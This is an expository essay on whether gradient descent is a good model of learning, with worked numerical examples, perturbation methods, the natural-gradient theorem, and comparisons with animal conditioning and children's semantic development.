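# Gradient descent as a model of learning, and how it differs from human learning

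## What is gradient descent, and what is claimed when it is called a model of learning?

Gradient descent is a method for improving a system that has many adjustable numbers and a single measure of how badly it is doing. Each step involves calculating how the measure would change if each number moved slightly, then moving each number a little in the direction that lowers the measure. Engineers train nearly all current AI systems this way, including large language models. Some neuroscientists and psychologists also propose it as an account of how brains learn, or at least of how anything as large as a brain could learn. These are different claims, and people who argue about whether "the brain does gradient descent" often have different ones in mind.

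The systems in question are neural networks, which are made of simple connected units and loosely imitate neurons and synapses. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes a number on. Each connection has a *weight*, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, much like the strength of a synapse. A *learning rule* is any recipe for changing weights or synapses with experience. The classic rule from biology is *Hebbian learning*, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together. It uses no error signal, so the connection grows stronger whether or not the activity helped the animal.

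Gradient descent uses a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the system is doing and that training is meant to reduce. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step against the gradient.

### Two weights, worked through

The smallest network in which anything interesting happens has two weights in a row. A number x comes in, the first connection multiplies it by w1, and the second multiplies the result by w2:

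output = w2 · w1 · x

Let x be 1 and let the right answer, the target, also be 1. Suppose w1 starts at 0.5 and w2 at 0.8. The output is then 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. For the loss, take half the square of the miss, ½(output − target)², which comes to 0.18. (The half is only there to cancel a 2 later.)

We can estimate how the loss responds to w1 by changing w1 slightly. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the output to 0.408 and the loss to 0.1752. The loss falls by about 0.0048 for a change of 0.01 in w1, a rate of roughly −0.48. Calculus gives this rate directly. The loss changes with the output at a rate of (output − target), which is −0.6, and the output changes with w1 at a rate of w2 · x, which is 0.8. By the chain rule, the rate for w1 is the product of these two, −0.48. For w2, the second factor is w1 · x, or 0.5, so the rate is −0.30. The pair (−0.48, −0.30) is the gradient. Both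 entries are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and w1 currently has the greater effect.

With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.048 to 0.548 and w2 rises by 0.030 to 0.830. The output is now about 0.455 and the loss about 0.149. A second step, using a recalculated gradient, brings the loss to about 0.120. The steps have to be small because the gradient describes the slope only at the current weights. With a step size of 3, the weights would jump to 1.94 and 1.70, the output would overshoot to about 3.3, and the loss would be about 2.64, almost fifteen times the starting loss.

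One of the two factors that gave −0.48 was w2, so the right change to w1 depends on the value of a different weight, further along. If w2 were −0.8, the output would be −0.4, the rate for w1 would be +1.12, and w1 should go down. If w2 were 0, the rate for w1 would also be 0, because changing w1 could not affect the output. A connection's own activity is therefore not enough to determine which way its weight should move. Working out which weights or synapses contributed to a result, and how each should change, is called the *credit assignment* problem. The biological objections to gradient-based learning mostly start with this problem, since it is far from obvious how information about the strength of one synapse could reach another.

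In principle, nudging weights one at a time solves credit assignment for a network of any size. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) calls this the "twiddle" algorithm. It perturbs one weight, checks whether the loss went down, keeps or reverses the change, and moves on to the next weight. Each nudge requires another run of the whole network, so the work grows with the square of the number of weights. *Backpropagation* computes the gradient for every weight by passing error information backwards through the network. Its work grows only in proportion to the number of weights, as *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) points out. With a billion weights, a single step takes a billion runs by nudging but one backward sweep by backpropagation.

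Backpropagation saves computation by reusing results. In the example, the −0.6 applied to both weights but had to be calculated only once. In a deeper network, backpropagation starts from the miss at the output and works back one layer at a time, multiplying the quantities it already has for the layer above by the weights in between. Backpropagation is one way to obtain the gradient that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for brains because a learner could in principle do gradient descent without backpropagation.

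### From a box of knobs to hidden units

The single-layer version of this method is older than the name. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described a machine called Adaline, about the size of a lunch pail. The operator set a crude pattern, such as a letter T, on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each of which fed in +1 or −1. Sixteen knobs held the weights and a seventeenth set the threshold. Another switch gave the desired answer, and a meter showed the error. The operator turned all 17 knobs by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each removed one seventeenth of it, and then moved on to the next pattern. Widrow and Hoff remarked that the operator did not need to think during this routine, and that the machine could usually adapt after ten to twenty patterns.

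The routine follows a gradient, although nobody measured one. With a single layer there is no w2 to account for, so the rate for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, up to a sign. Every input is +1 or −1, so all 17 rates have the same size, which is why the operator could turn every knob equally far. Credit assignment is easy here because every weight affects the output directly.

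A single Adaline can make only those distinctions that a weighted sum of its inputs can express. Widrow and Hoff knew this, and wrote that networks of Adalines would be far more general and no harder to adapt. They were optimistic about the difficulty, because a workable way of training the inner layers did not come into wide use for another quarter of a century.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used gradient descent to train networks with hidden units, the units between input and output. A task specifies the correct output but not what the hidden units should do, so the training procedure has to determine what each one represents. One task in the paper was to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up the inputs can't solve the task. A network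 with two hidden units solved it after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns. For each hidden unit, the weights at matching positions on either side of the middle were equal and opposite, and the weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical pattern cancelled out exactly.

Their other well-known task used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network had to complete facts of the form "Colin has-aunt ...". Rumelhart and his co-authors trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it then got the remaining four right. Four facts make a very small test, and the features the network learned are more persuasive. The input gave each person a separate unit and contained nothing explicit about nationality, generation or branch of the family, but training produced hidden units that encoded each of these.

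The obvious weakness of gradient descent, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged, is that it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. They had run into bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few extra connections provided ways around them.

The procedure was not new in 1986. According to an online history, *backstory of backpropagation*, Seppo Linnainmaa had it in an unpublished Finnish master's thesis of 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but could not publish it until about 1982, the year Rumelhart reinvented it. The 1986 paper made the procedure well enough known that nobody had to reinvent it again. The paper ends by conceding that the procedure, in its current form, is "not a plausible model of learning in brains", which later enthusiasts have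 tended to overlook. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Francis Crick (1989), the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made the same objection to the whole field. He called most such networks "unrealistic in important respects", partly because error signals would have to travel rapidly backwards along axons.

### The same procedure in a language model

Engineers had no reason to limit their training methods to what axons can do. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes stochastic gradient descent as still the effectively universal standard for leading models. "Stochastic" means that the trainer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, because using all the data for every step would take far too long.

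*Pretraining* is the first and largest phase of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Backpropagation then calculates how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, as it did with w1 and w2.

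*Reinforcement learning*, which usually comes afterwards, means learning from rewards that follow actions, without being shown the right action. Here the model writes an answer, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores it. The score comes from outside the network, and its derivative generally can't be computed. Marblestone and colleagues note that a learner in this position has to do some form of twiddling, which means trying things and seeing what happens. But once an answer has a score, backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the probability of producing that answer, and a gradient step makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Much of this process is therefore still gradient descent, with a different loss.

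Both phases are *in-weights learning*, which is stored as changes to the model's weights. They differ from *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from the text of a conversation while its weights stay fixed.

### Four claims under one name

A standard way to distinguish theories of this kind is by the level at which they explain a system that processes information. The vision scientist David Marr described three such levels in 1982, which multiplication can illustrate. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, here the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as long multiplication or repeated addition. The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure, such as pencil and paper or transistors. An explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. Knowing that a child and a pocket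 calculator both multiply doesn't tell us how either does it.

Someone who calls gradient descent a model of learning may be making only a computational-level claim, that learning amounts to reducing a loss. Marblestone and colleagues defend a version of this claim in which the brain optimises many losses, which they call "cost functions", that differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. They also recognise that the claim could easily become empty, since nearly anything can be described as optimisation. Physicists treat moving bodies as minimising a quantity called action, and evolution optimises the fitness of whatever replicates. Even some forms of Hebbian learning minimise a loss (the error in reconstructing the input from a compressed summary of it), although their learning rules contain no error term.

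It is therefore easy to find a loss that fits what an animal learned. Better evidence would come from naming the loss beforehand and predicting what people will learn to do when an experimenter changes the penalties. Marblestone and colleagues point to human movement, where people limit the energy they use and their risk of injury. This supports the view that the finished behaviour is close to optimal. It is weaker support for a claim about learning, since much of that behaviour could have evolved rather than been learned.

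The claim that brains estimate gradients is much stronger. It belongs to the algorithmic level, and anyone who makes it must eventually explain how the brain implements the algorithm. The two-weight network suggests a clean test. If we flip w2 from 0.8 to −0.8 and change the target from 1 to 0.2, the output becomes −0.4, but the miss is still −0.6 and the activity on both sides of the first connection is unchanged. A Hebbian rule, or a rule that sends the same bare error to every synapse, would change w1 exactly as before. Under gradient descent, the rate for w1 goes from −0.48 to +0.48, so w1 should move the other way. Nobody can run such a clean test in a living brain, but experimenters can look for traces of gradient estimation, such as signals that specify which way individual neurons should change, or learning that stops when something blocks those signals.

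The argument from biological implausibility carries less weight against this claim than it seems to. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible", which is a fair report of a common view. But that objection applies to the textbook procedure, and twiddling, which changes each weight slightly and measures the effect on the error, also estimates gradients, though slowly. Showing that brains do not run backpropagation would still leave open whether they estimate the gradient in another way.

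O'Reilly argues in the opposite direction. He says that error backpropagation is the only learning mechanism shown to scale towards human-level intelligence, that this is now more or less settled, and that a sufficient theory of the neocortex must therefore approximate it. He places backpropagation at Marr's computational level, although it is a procedure and so fits more naturally at the algorithmic level. This placement matters because it lets him turn a fact about what engineers have got working into a requirement on brains. His argument may well be a sensible guess about where to look, but the success of language models is not an observation of a cortex, and O'Reilly has a circuit theory of his own to defend.

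Another claim is that human behaviour follows the same course as a trained network's. Psychologists can test this without measuring the brain, by comparing the errors people and networks make along the way, the order in which they master things, the shape of their learning curves, and how they handle new cases. They can also compare retention and *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. Networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, the rapid loss of an earlier skill when they are trained on a new one, whereas people ordinarily manage *continual learning*, which means learning over a long period without losing what was learned before.

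The family-tree network shows that a model can learn something similar to what a person learns, but by a different process. Its hidden units sorted people by generation and branch, much as a person might. But it needed 1,500 sweeps through 100 facts to do so, and few people would claim that a person gets to know a family this way.

Behaviour provides limited evidence about the brain's learning rule. Two learners with the same rule can behave quite differently if they have met different data or have different *priors*, meaning what each is disposed to assume before it meets the data of a task. Different rules can also produce similar learning curves. Psychologists have long used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a relative of Widrow and Hoff's rule, to describe conditioning in animals, but a good fit to the animals' behaviour does not show what their synapses are doing.

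The most modest claim is that gradient descent proves that a large network can learn, and perhaps nothing more. Rumelhart and colleagues said something close to this in 1986. They denied that their procedure was a model of the brain, but argued that it showed useful internal representations can arise from small changes to weights, and that this made it worth looking for more plausible ways of doing the same thing. One working network is enough to establish that such learning is possible, and no finding in neuroscience could overturn that.

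When a network learns a skill by gradient descent, its success shows only that the skill can be learned from the kind of data and feedback it received. If it was trained on a vast supply of examples, each with a target attached, that does not show that the skill can be learned from what a child gets. Marblestone and colleagues stress how little instruction with targets the world provides. The relevant evidence is therefore a trained network whose data and feedback resemble a person's. Whether gradient descent is enough for building capable machines is a separate question, because a machine may have all the data its builders can collect, and it can work well even if no brain has ever followed a gradient.

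## Why should any learner follow a gradient?

A learner that improves by small changes has to move roughly with the gradient, whether or not it computes one. The geometry of slopes implies this, whatever the facts about neurons. This result is the main reason theorists take gradients seriously even when they doubt every existing proposal for how a brain might find them.

### Which small changes help

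When a learner changes its weights slightly, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each weight's change times that weight's entry in the gradient. This sum is called the inner product of the change and the gradient. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) makes a negative inner product a basic requirement for any theory of what synaptic changes are good for. Geometrically, the change must make an acute angle with the negative gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

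The two-weight network shows how loose this requirement is. With w1 at 0.5 and w2 at 0.8, the negative gradient is (0.48, 0.30), so both weights should rise. Suppose a rule instead raises w1 by 0.01 and lowers w2 by 0.01. It moves w2 the wrong way, but the loss still falls, from 0.18 to about 0.178, because the step makes an acute angle of 77 degrees with the downhill direction. A rule can move many individual weights the wrong way and still reduce the loss.

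The argument holds only for small changes. A large jump can succeed even at an obtuse angle. For example, setting both weights to −1 gives a perfect output, although it moves both the "wrong" way. The slope at the starting point doesn't indicate that solution, so a learner that made such jumps would need another way to choose them.

Raman and O'Leary (2021) state in *Frozen algorithms* that any learning rule that moves in small steps, including those called "gradient-free", must on average move against the gradient. Blake Richards and Konrad Kording drew on this to argue the thesis in the title of their 2023 article, *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*. Physiologists who study plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change, have wanted to know which changes help the animal, and a small change helps when it lines up with the negative gradient.

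On this reading, the classic mechanisms are partial estimates of a gradient. The rate for w1 was the product of the miss at the output, the weight w2 and the input x. A Hebbian synapse doesn't change when its input is silent, which captures the role of x. A synapse that changes only when a reward differs from what the animal expected captures something like the miss, but neither mechanism includes w2. So "always" fairly describes what physiologists were looking for, but it isn't evidence that they had found a full gradient.

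### The price of finding a good direction by trial

Half of all directions make an acute angle with the negative gradient, so a small random change to a learner's weights has about an even chance of improving performance. A learner could therefore change all its weights at random, keep the change if performance improves and reverse it if performance gets worse. Raman and O'Leary point out that a synapse could plausibly do this, since it needs only a trace of its own latest change and a single performance signal broadcast to all synapses.

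Most of these changes reduce the loss very little. Per unit of distance moved, the loss falls by the steepness of the slope times the cosine of the angle between the change and the downhill direction. This cosine is 1 straight downhill and 0 at right angles to it. With N weights, the squares of a direction's cosines with the N perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its squared cosine with any particular line averages 1/N, and a typical cosine is on the order of 1/√N. For the keep-or-reverse rule, Raman and O'Leary's calculation gives an average cosine of √(2/(πN)), which is 0.08 for a hundred weights, 0.0008 for a million and 0.000025 for a billion.

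The real disadvantage is larger still, because a poorly aimed step must also be short. Slopes curve, so a step that goes too far starts to climb again. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* gives the best step length as the steepness times the cosine, divided by the upward curvature along the step. A step of that length reduces the loss by (steepness × cosine)² / (2 × curvature). Because this gain depends on the square of the cosine, if the loss curves equally in every direction, a random step achieves on average 1/N of what a gradient step achieves, rather than 1/√N.

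Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked this out exactly for a single-layer network and corrected an earlier claim that the slowdown grows only with the square root. Their network had n inputs and m outputs, so it had mn weights, and it had to copy a "teacher" network from random examples. They compared gradient descent with two trial-and-error methods. *Weight perturbation* adds random noise to every weight and moves the weights according to whether the error went up or down. *Node perturbation* adds the noise to the outputs, then assigns credit to each weight in proportion to the input it carried.

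When each method runs at its own best learning rate, the error shrinks at these approximate speeds:

| Method | Random numbers per trial | Error left after t examples | Examples needed to cut the error to 37%, for n = 20 and m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | (1 − 1/n)^t | 20 |
| Node perturbation | m | (1 − 1/(mn))^t | 500 |
| Weight perturbation | mn | (1 − 1/(mn²))^t | 10,000 |

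Node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of m, and weight perturbation is slower again by a factor of n. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) explains that node perturbation is faster than weight perturbation because it uses prior knowledge that the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so it doesn't have to explore every weight separately. Werfel and colleagues found that changing all the weights at once scales in the same way as the slow "twiddle" method, which changes them one at a time.

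They also found that all three methods produce identical learning curves if the learning rate is the same and small enough. At that rate, the sideways parts of the random changes have no first-order effect on the error, so only the downhill part matters. But this requires slowing gradient descent to a rate at which the worst method still works. In a two-layer network with ten units in each layer, the three curves matched at a learning rate of 0.0004. Weight perturbation failed at 0.004, and by 0.04 node perturbation had failed too.

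### Why random search can work with billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by trial and error, which the results above seem to rule out for models of that size. Fine-tuning a model means training it further after pretraining. Their method, *evolution strategies*, makes many slightly perturbed copies of a model, scores each one, and shifts the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. It needs no backward pass through the network.

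A likely explanation is that the progress a random step makes depends on the number of directions in which the loss curves, rather than on the number of weights. Suppose the loss curves equally in d directions and is flat in all the others. A random step then lies mostly in directions that don't affect the loss, so it can safely be much longer. The average squared cosine between the step and the gradient is still 1/N, but the average curvature along the step has also fallen, to d/N of its former value. The N cancels, so a random step of the best length achieves on average 1/d of what a gradient step achieves. With a billion weights and d equal to 100, that is a hundredth instead of a billionth.

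Werfel and colleagues note that their network was a kind of worst case, and that trial and error does better than their formulas suggest when a problem is effectively lower-dimensional. Teaching a pretrained language model a new task is plausibly such a problem, because the model already has most of the abilities the task requires and only needs to use them differently. This is still an inference, because a theorem about linear networks can't establish it. It also gives no reason to expect random search to do well at pretraining, when the model still has nearly everything to learn.

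*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites an analysis by Züge and colleagues in which weight perturbation matches or beats node perturbation, depending on the length of trials and how many dimensions the task really has. Node perturbation draws fresh noise at every moment of a trial, so a long trial contains many random events that all share one score. Weight perturbation can keep the same noise throughout. Reinforcement learning with language models has a difficulty similar to node perturbation's, because a long answer involves hundreds of random choices of the next piece of text and gets a single score at the end. This may be part of why evolution strategies can compete with it.

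Evolution strategies also follow a gradient, because the updates from both perturbation methods equal the gradient step when averaged over the noise.

A brain can also learn from more than one score. Raman and O'Leary imagine a tennis coach who marks each serve out of ten. The player learns far more if she knows which parts of the serve earned the mark, such as keeping her head up or hitting harder. Similarly, if different groups of synapses control different parts of a behaviour and each group receives its own signal, each has a smaller search problem. Raman and O'Leary argue that evolution has built some of this separation into the brain's wiring. Their main example is the fruit fly's centre for learning about odours, where different reward signals go to different compartments.

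They also point out that a very inaccurate rule can still be useful in a large brain if its accuracy does not decline with size. In a network with a billion weights, a rule whose changes had a cosine of only 0.1 with the gradient would be about 4,000 times better aligned with it than a random change that the learner kept or reversed depending on whether it helped.

### Any rule that learns is steepest descent by some measure

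*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves a corollary of the acute-angle condition. If a learning rule reduces a loss and its changes are continuous or small, it can be written as a form of steepest descent.

The theorem depends on how we measure distance, because the steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most per unit of distance. Ordinary gradient descent uses Euclidean distance, in which a change of 0.01 counts the same whichever weight it applies to. *Natural gradient descent*, a method due to Shun-ichi Amari, allows other measures of distance. A symmetric matrix M, called a metric, sets the squared length of a step a to be aᵀMa, and every nonzero step must have a positive length. The steepest direction is then given by M⁻¹ times the negative gradient.

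Take an example with two weights. Let the negative gradient be y = (1, 0), so that all the improvement comes from raising the first weight. Let the learner's actual update be g = (1, 1), which raises both. The angle between them is 45 degrees. We need a metric that turns g into y, and the best-behaved one is

M = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (1, 0). Measured with M, the step (1, 0) has a length of √1.5, or about 1.22, and the learner's step (1, 1) has a length of exactly 1. Both steps lower the loss by the same amount to first order, so the learner's step lowers it more per unit of distance, and no other direction does better. The seemingly sloppy update is steepest descent for a learner whose measure of distance makes moving both weights together a shorter step than moving the first alone.

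The general recipe adds two parts:

M = yyᵀ / (yᵀg) + a matrix built from the directions perpendicular to g

The first part turns g into y. The second part gives zero when it acts on g, so it doesn't change that result, and it gives a positive length to every step whose length would be zero under the first part alone. The recipe works only if yᵀg is positive, which is the acute-angle condition again. Shoji and colleagues also show that every valid metric has this form.

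Some metrics distort distance more than others, and the *condition number* measures by how much. It is the largest squared length that the metric gives to any step of ordinary length 1, divided by the smallest. The ordinary ruler has a condition number of 1. If ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the lowest condition number that any valid metric can achieve is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

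The required condition number is 5.83 at 45 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The theorem also covers the keep-or-reverse rule, but only with an extremely distorted metric. With a billion weights, a typical change under that rule would need a condition number of around six billion.

### Does this make "the brain does gradient descent" empty?

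If we mean only what the theorem guarantees, saying that a learner follows "natural gradient descent for some loss and some metric" adds little to saying that it reduces some loss. We build the metric after the fact, from the learner's update and the gradient, and we may build a new one at every step. We can do this for any update at an acute angle to the negative gradient.

In one example, Shoji and colleagues take a stable linear system, one that settles to rest by itself, and write its motion as natural gradient descent. A weight on a spring that comes to rest through friction is such a system, and nobody would call it a learner. Mathematicians already knew that these systems can be written in this form. In their 2024 paper, Shoji and colleagues extend the result to step-by-step and random learning rules and identify all the valid metrics.

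The paper also covers learners whose performance sometimes gets worse, provided that it improves over a longer window. For these learners, it replaces the loss with its average over the window. This makes the description even looser, because the average depends on what the learner does next.

A theorist can choose the loss as freely as the metric. Bredenberg and Savin observe that a change that reduces one loss also reduces infinitely many others. For example, a small step in the direction (1, 1) reduces any loss whose negative gradient has entries with a positive sum, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2). They conclude that picking one loss from such a family reveals the theorist's preferences and nothing about the system. In the extreme case, the theorist declares that the brain's goal is to do exactly what it does, which fits every observation without predicting any.

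So the closing suggestion by Shoji and colleagues, that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes", is true in a sense that should be uncontroversial but doesn't settle any dispute. People sometimes reject gradient accounts of the brain because some biological rule doesn't follow the ordinary gradient, and the theorem means this is no longer a sufficient reason. It also means that showing a rule can be written as gradient descent is no longer an achievement.

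The claim that a learner follows a gradient, like the bare claim that learning reduces a loss, can be tested if its free parts are fixed in advance, starting with the loss. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* used gradient descent to train a model of the monkey visual system on the same task that monkeys were learning, then compared the model's changes with those in the animals, which might not have matched. The paper uses gradient descent to work out how the visual system ought to change and does not claim that it is the mechanism.

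The metric is just as much an empirical matter, and Surace et al. (2020) discuss how to choose one in theories of the brain. Suppose one synapse is ten times as strong as another, and their entries in the gradient are equal. Under the ordinary Euclidean metric, both should change by the same amount. If distance is instead measured by the percentage by which a synapse changes, the natural gradient step for the stronger synapse is a hundred times larger. An experimenter who could measure synapses well enough would see the difference.

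The acute-angle condition allows any angle under 90 degrees, and almost everything of practical interest lies within that range. An angle of 30 degrees would suggest that the brain has a good way of assigning credit, while one just under 90 degrees would suggest trial and error. But the angle is meaningful only once the loss is specified, and a smaller angle is not always better. *Beyond gradients* (Scott and Frank, 2024) describes a way of controlling interference between tasks that outperforms ordinary gradient descent when a network keeps learning new things. A change that is ideal for today's task may damage performance on yesterday's, so a learner that needs both skills should sometimes depart from the gradient for today's task. Its update is then closer to the gradient of a broader loss that includes both tasks.

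### Deriving the rule from the learner's circumstances

The theorem rewrites a given learning rule. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) instead ask which rule a learner should use, given what it knows and can control. They start by penalizing both changes to the weights and being wrong.

For a single step, the learner should choose the change Δ that minimises

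|Δ|² / (2η) + loss after the change

where η sets how cheap it is to move. If the learner knows only the local slope, the answer is a step of η times the negative gradient. Ordinary gradient descent is therefore the best policy for a learner that sees the slope beneath it, pays the same price for moving any weight, and plans one step ahead.

Each of these assumptions can change, and the best rule changes with it. Vastola and colleagues add up both costs over the whole future, with later costs counting for less. A learner that discounts the future heavily should still do gradient descent. A more patient one should carry *momentum*, which means continuing partly in the direction it was already going. In one of their examples the loss has two valleys, and gradient descent settles in the shallower one. The best long-term path climbs out, accepting a higher loss for a while, and ends in the deeper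 valley. (They computed that path with the whole landscape in view, which no real learner has.)

If some changes to the weights are penalized more than others, the best rule is natural gradient descent, and the metric measures how heavily each change is penalized. If the learner has to estimate the landscape from noisy slopes, the resulting rule resembles Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that takes smaller steps where recent gradients have been inconsistent.

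The case that matters most for biology is a learner that only partly controls its weights. Synapses weaken and drift for reasons unrelated to the task. Vastola and colleagues compare this to a wind that makes some directions harder to travel in. Under some winds, the best path spirals and settles away from the lowest point of the loss, because staying there would take more effort than the lower loss justifies. Such a path need not be plain gradient descent on any function.

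Vastola and colleagues mean something different by a gradient rule than Shoji and colleagues do, which is why their results appear to conflict. Shoji's theorem covers metrics that change from moment to moment, while Vastola's result concerns descent under the ordinary Euclidean metric. Vastola and colleagues criticize Shoji's earlier paper for assuming that natural gradient descent is optimal. That seems a little unfair, since the theorem isn't about optimality, but they are right that it gives no reason for a learner to have one metric rather than another.

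The emptiness objection can be raised against their own framework too, because a theorist who is free to choose the loss, the penalty on movement, the wind and the learner's beliefs could probably make many rules look optimal. But some of these ingredients can be measured. Experimenters can observe how synapses drift when an animal is learning nothing, then test whether the changes during learning are the ones that would best compensate for that drift. The framework also leaves out the memory and computation a rule requires, as Vastola and colleagues acknowledge, so a rule can be ideal under the framework even if the brain cannot carry it out.

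## Do people's errors and learning curves resemble those of a network?

In several kinds of task, people's errors and learning curves resemble those of a network, and the shared errors include some that few people would expect. The oldest evidence comes from animals, whose behaviour often fits the Widrow-Hoff rule, which was used to train Adaline, an early neural network. In other tasks, people go from guessing to near-perfect performance within a handful of trials, which doesn't look much like gradual descent.

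### Conditioning and Adaline's rule

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts something important, such as food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that the animal learns from the gap between what it expected and what it got. Navarro, in *RW1972*, gives the rule in a form that amounts to this:

change in the strength of a cue = αβ(λ − e)

Here λ is the size of the outcome and e is the animal's expectation, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The numbers α and β set the speed of learning for that cue and that outcome.

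This is Adaline's rule, which multiplies the error by the input. Here the input is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The rule is therefore gradient descent in a single-layer network, with αβ as the step size. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* credits Widrow and Hoff with describing the rule first, as a procedure for training networks.

The rule's best-known success is predicting an effect called blocking. Let αβ be 0.2 and λ be 1. An experimenter repeatedly pairs cue A with food, and A's strength rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and eventually to almost 1. The experimenter then presents A and a new cue, B, together with food. The expectation is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 0 and B gains nothing, however often it accompanies food. Without the earlier training on A alone, each cue would have gained 0.2 on the first joint trial and 0.12 on the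 second, eventually settling at 0.5.

Animals do learn much less about B after training with A. A simple Hebbian rule gets this wrong, because B and the food still occur together and the connection between them should grow. Blocking is therefore good behavioural evidence that animals learn from errors in prediction. (Researchers later found a similar error signal in the firing of dopamine cells.)

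The rule fails if the experimenter reverses the order. Training with A and B together brings each to 0.5, and further training with A alone then raises A to 1. The rule leaves B at 0.5 because B is absent from the second phase. But people often lower their estimate of B, an effect called backward blocking, as if they had realised that A was responsible all along.

One repair is to code an absent cue as −1, as Adaline's switches did, instead of 0. The same error-times-input rule then raises A to 1 and lowers B to 0 during the second phase. So backward blocking is evidence against Rescorla and Wagner's model but not against gradient descent in general. But the theory is hard to refute if theorists can recode the inputs after seeing the result.

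*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* calls the model the most influential theory of associative learning to come from animal research in 25 years, and reports that equivalence to it had become a benchmark for network models. That benchmark is not very demanding, because a modeller can often meet it by building in the Widrow–Hoff rule.

Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, asked people to diagnose hypothetical patients from their symptoms. When one of two diseases is much rarer, the network's learning rule predicts that people will greatly overestimate how strongly the rare disease's most typical symptom indicates that disease, and the participants did.

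### Why broad distinctions come first

With repeated practice on the same material, a single-layer network improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Children's knowledge of the world doesn't seem to grow like that. It can change little for long periods and then reorganise abruptly. During those periods, children may hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. They also generally distinguish animals from inanimate objects before they distinguish one kind of animal from another.

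In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed that gradient descent produces all of these patterns once a network has a hidden layer. They studied *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add, as in the two-weight network w2 · w1 · x. The extra layer doesn't let such a network compute anything new, but it changes the course of learning.

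In a slightly extended version of their example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits the table of items and properties into separate patterns and gives each one a strength, s. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of only 1, because they account for less of the table.

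Let a be how much of a pattern the network has learned so far. If the initial weights are small, then in suitable units of time

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) makes learning slow down near the end, as it does in a single layer. The factor a comes from depth. The rate for w1 contained w2 and vice versa, so both weights change slowly when both are tiny. Learning is therefore too slow to notice at first, then accelerates, then levels off.

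If each a starts at one millionth, the pattern common to all four items is half learned at time 2.8, the distinction between animals and plants at 4.1, and the finer distinctions at 6.9. A single-layer network would half learn every pattern at the same time, 0.69.

The false beliefs follow from the same equations. The network's output for "a salmon can fly" is the sum of three contributions. The pattern common to all four items adds 0.25, because one item in four flies. The distinction between animals and plants adds another 0.25, because half of the animals fly. The distinction between canary and salmon subtracts 0.5, but the network learns this distinction last. The output therefore climbs from 0 to about 0.5 and then returns to 0, although no training example linked salmon with flying. The total error falls throughout, even while this error grows. Saxe and colleagues call the temporary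 rise an illusory correlation and prove that a single-layer network never produces one.

One short equation explains an impressive amount, but the match with children is qualitative and has an awkward exception. People tend to learn names of middling breadth, such as "bird", before either "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that such naming studies usually involve older participants than studies of broad distinctions do. They add that their theory would give middling categories an advantage if those categories were especially unlike one another. Both replies are reasonable, but they let the theory fit either order until someone measures the statistics of what children actually encounter.

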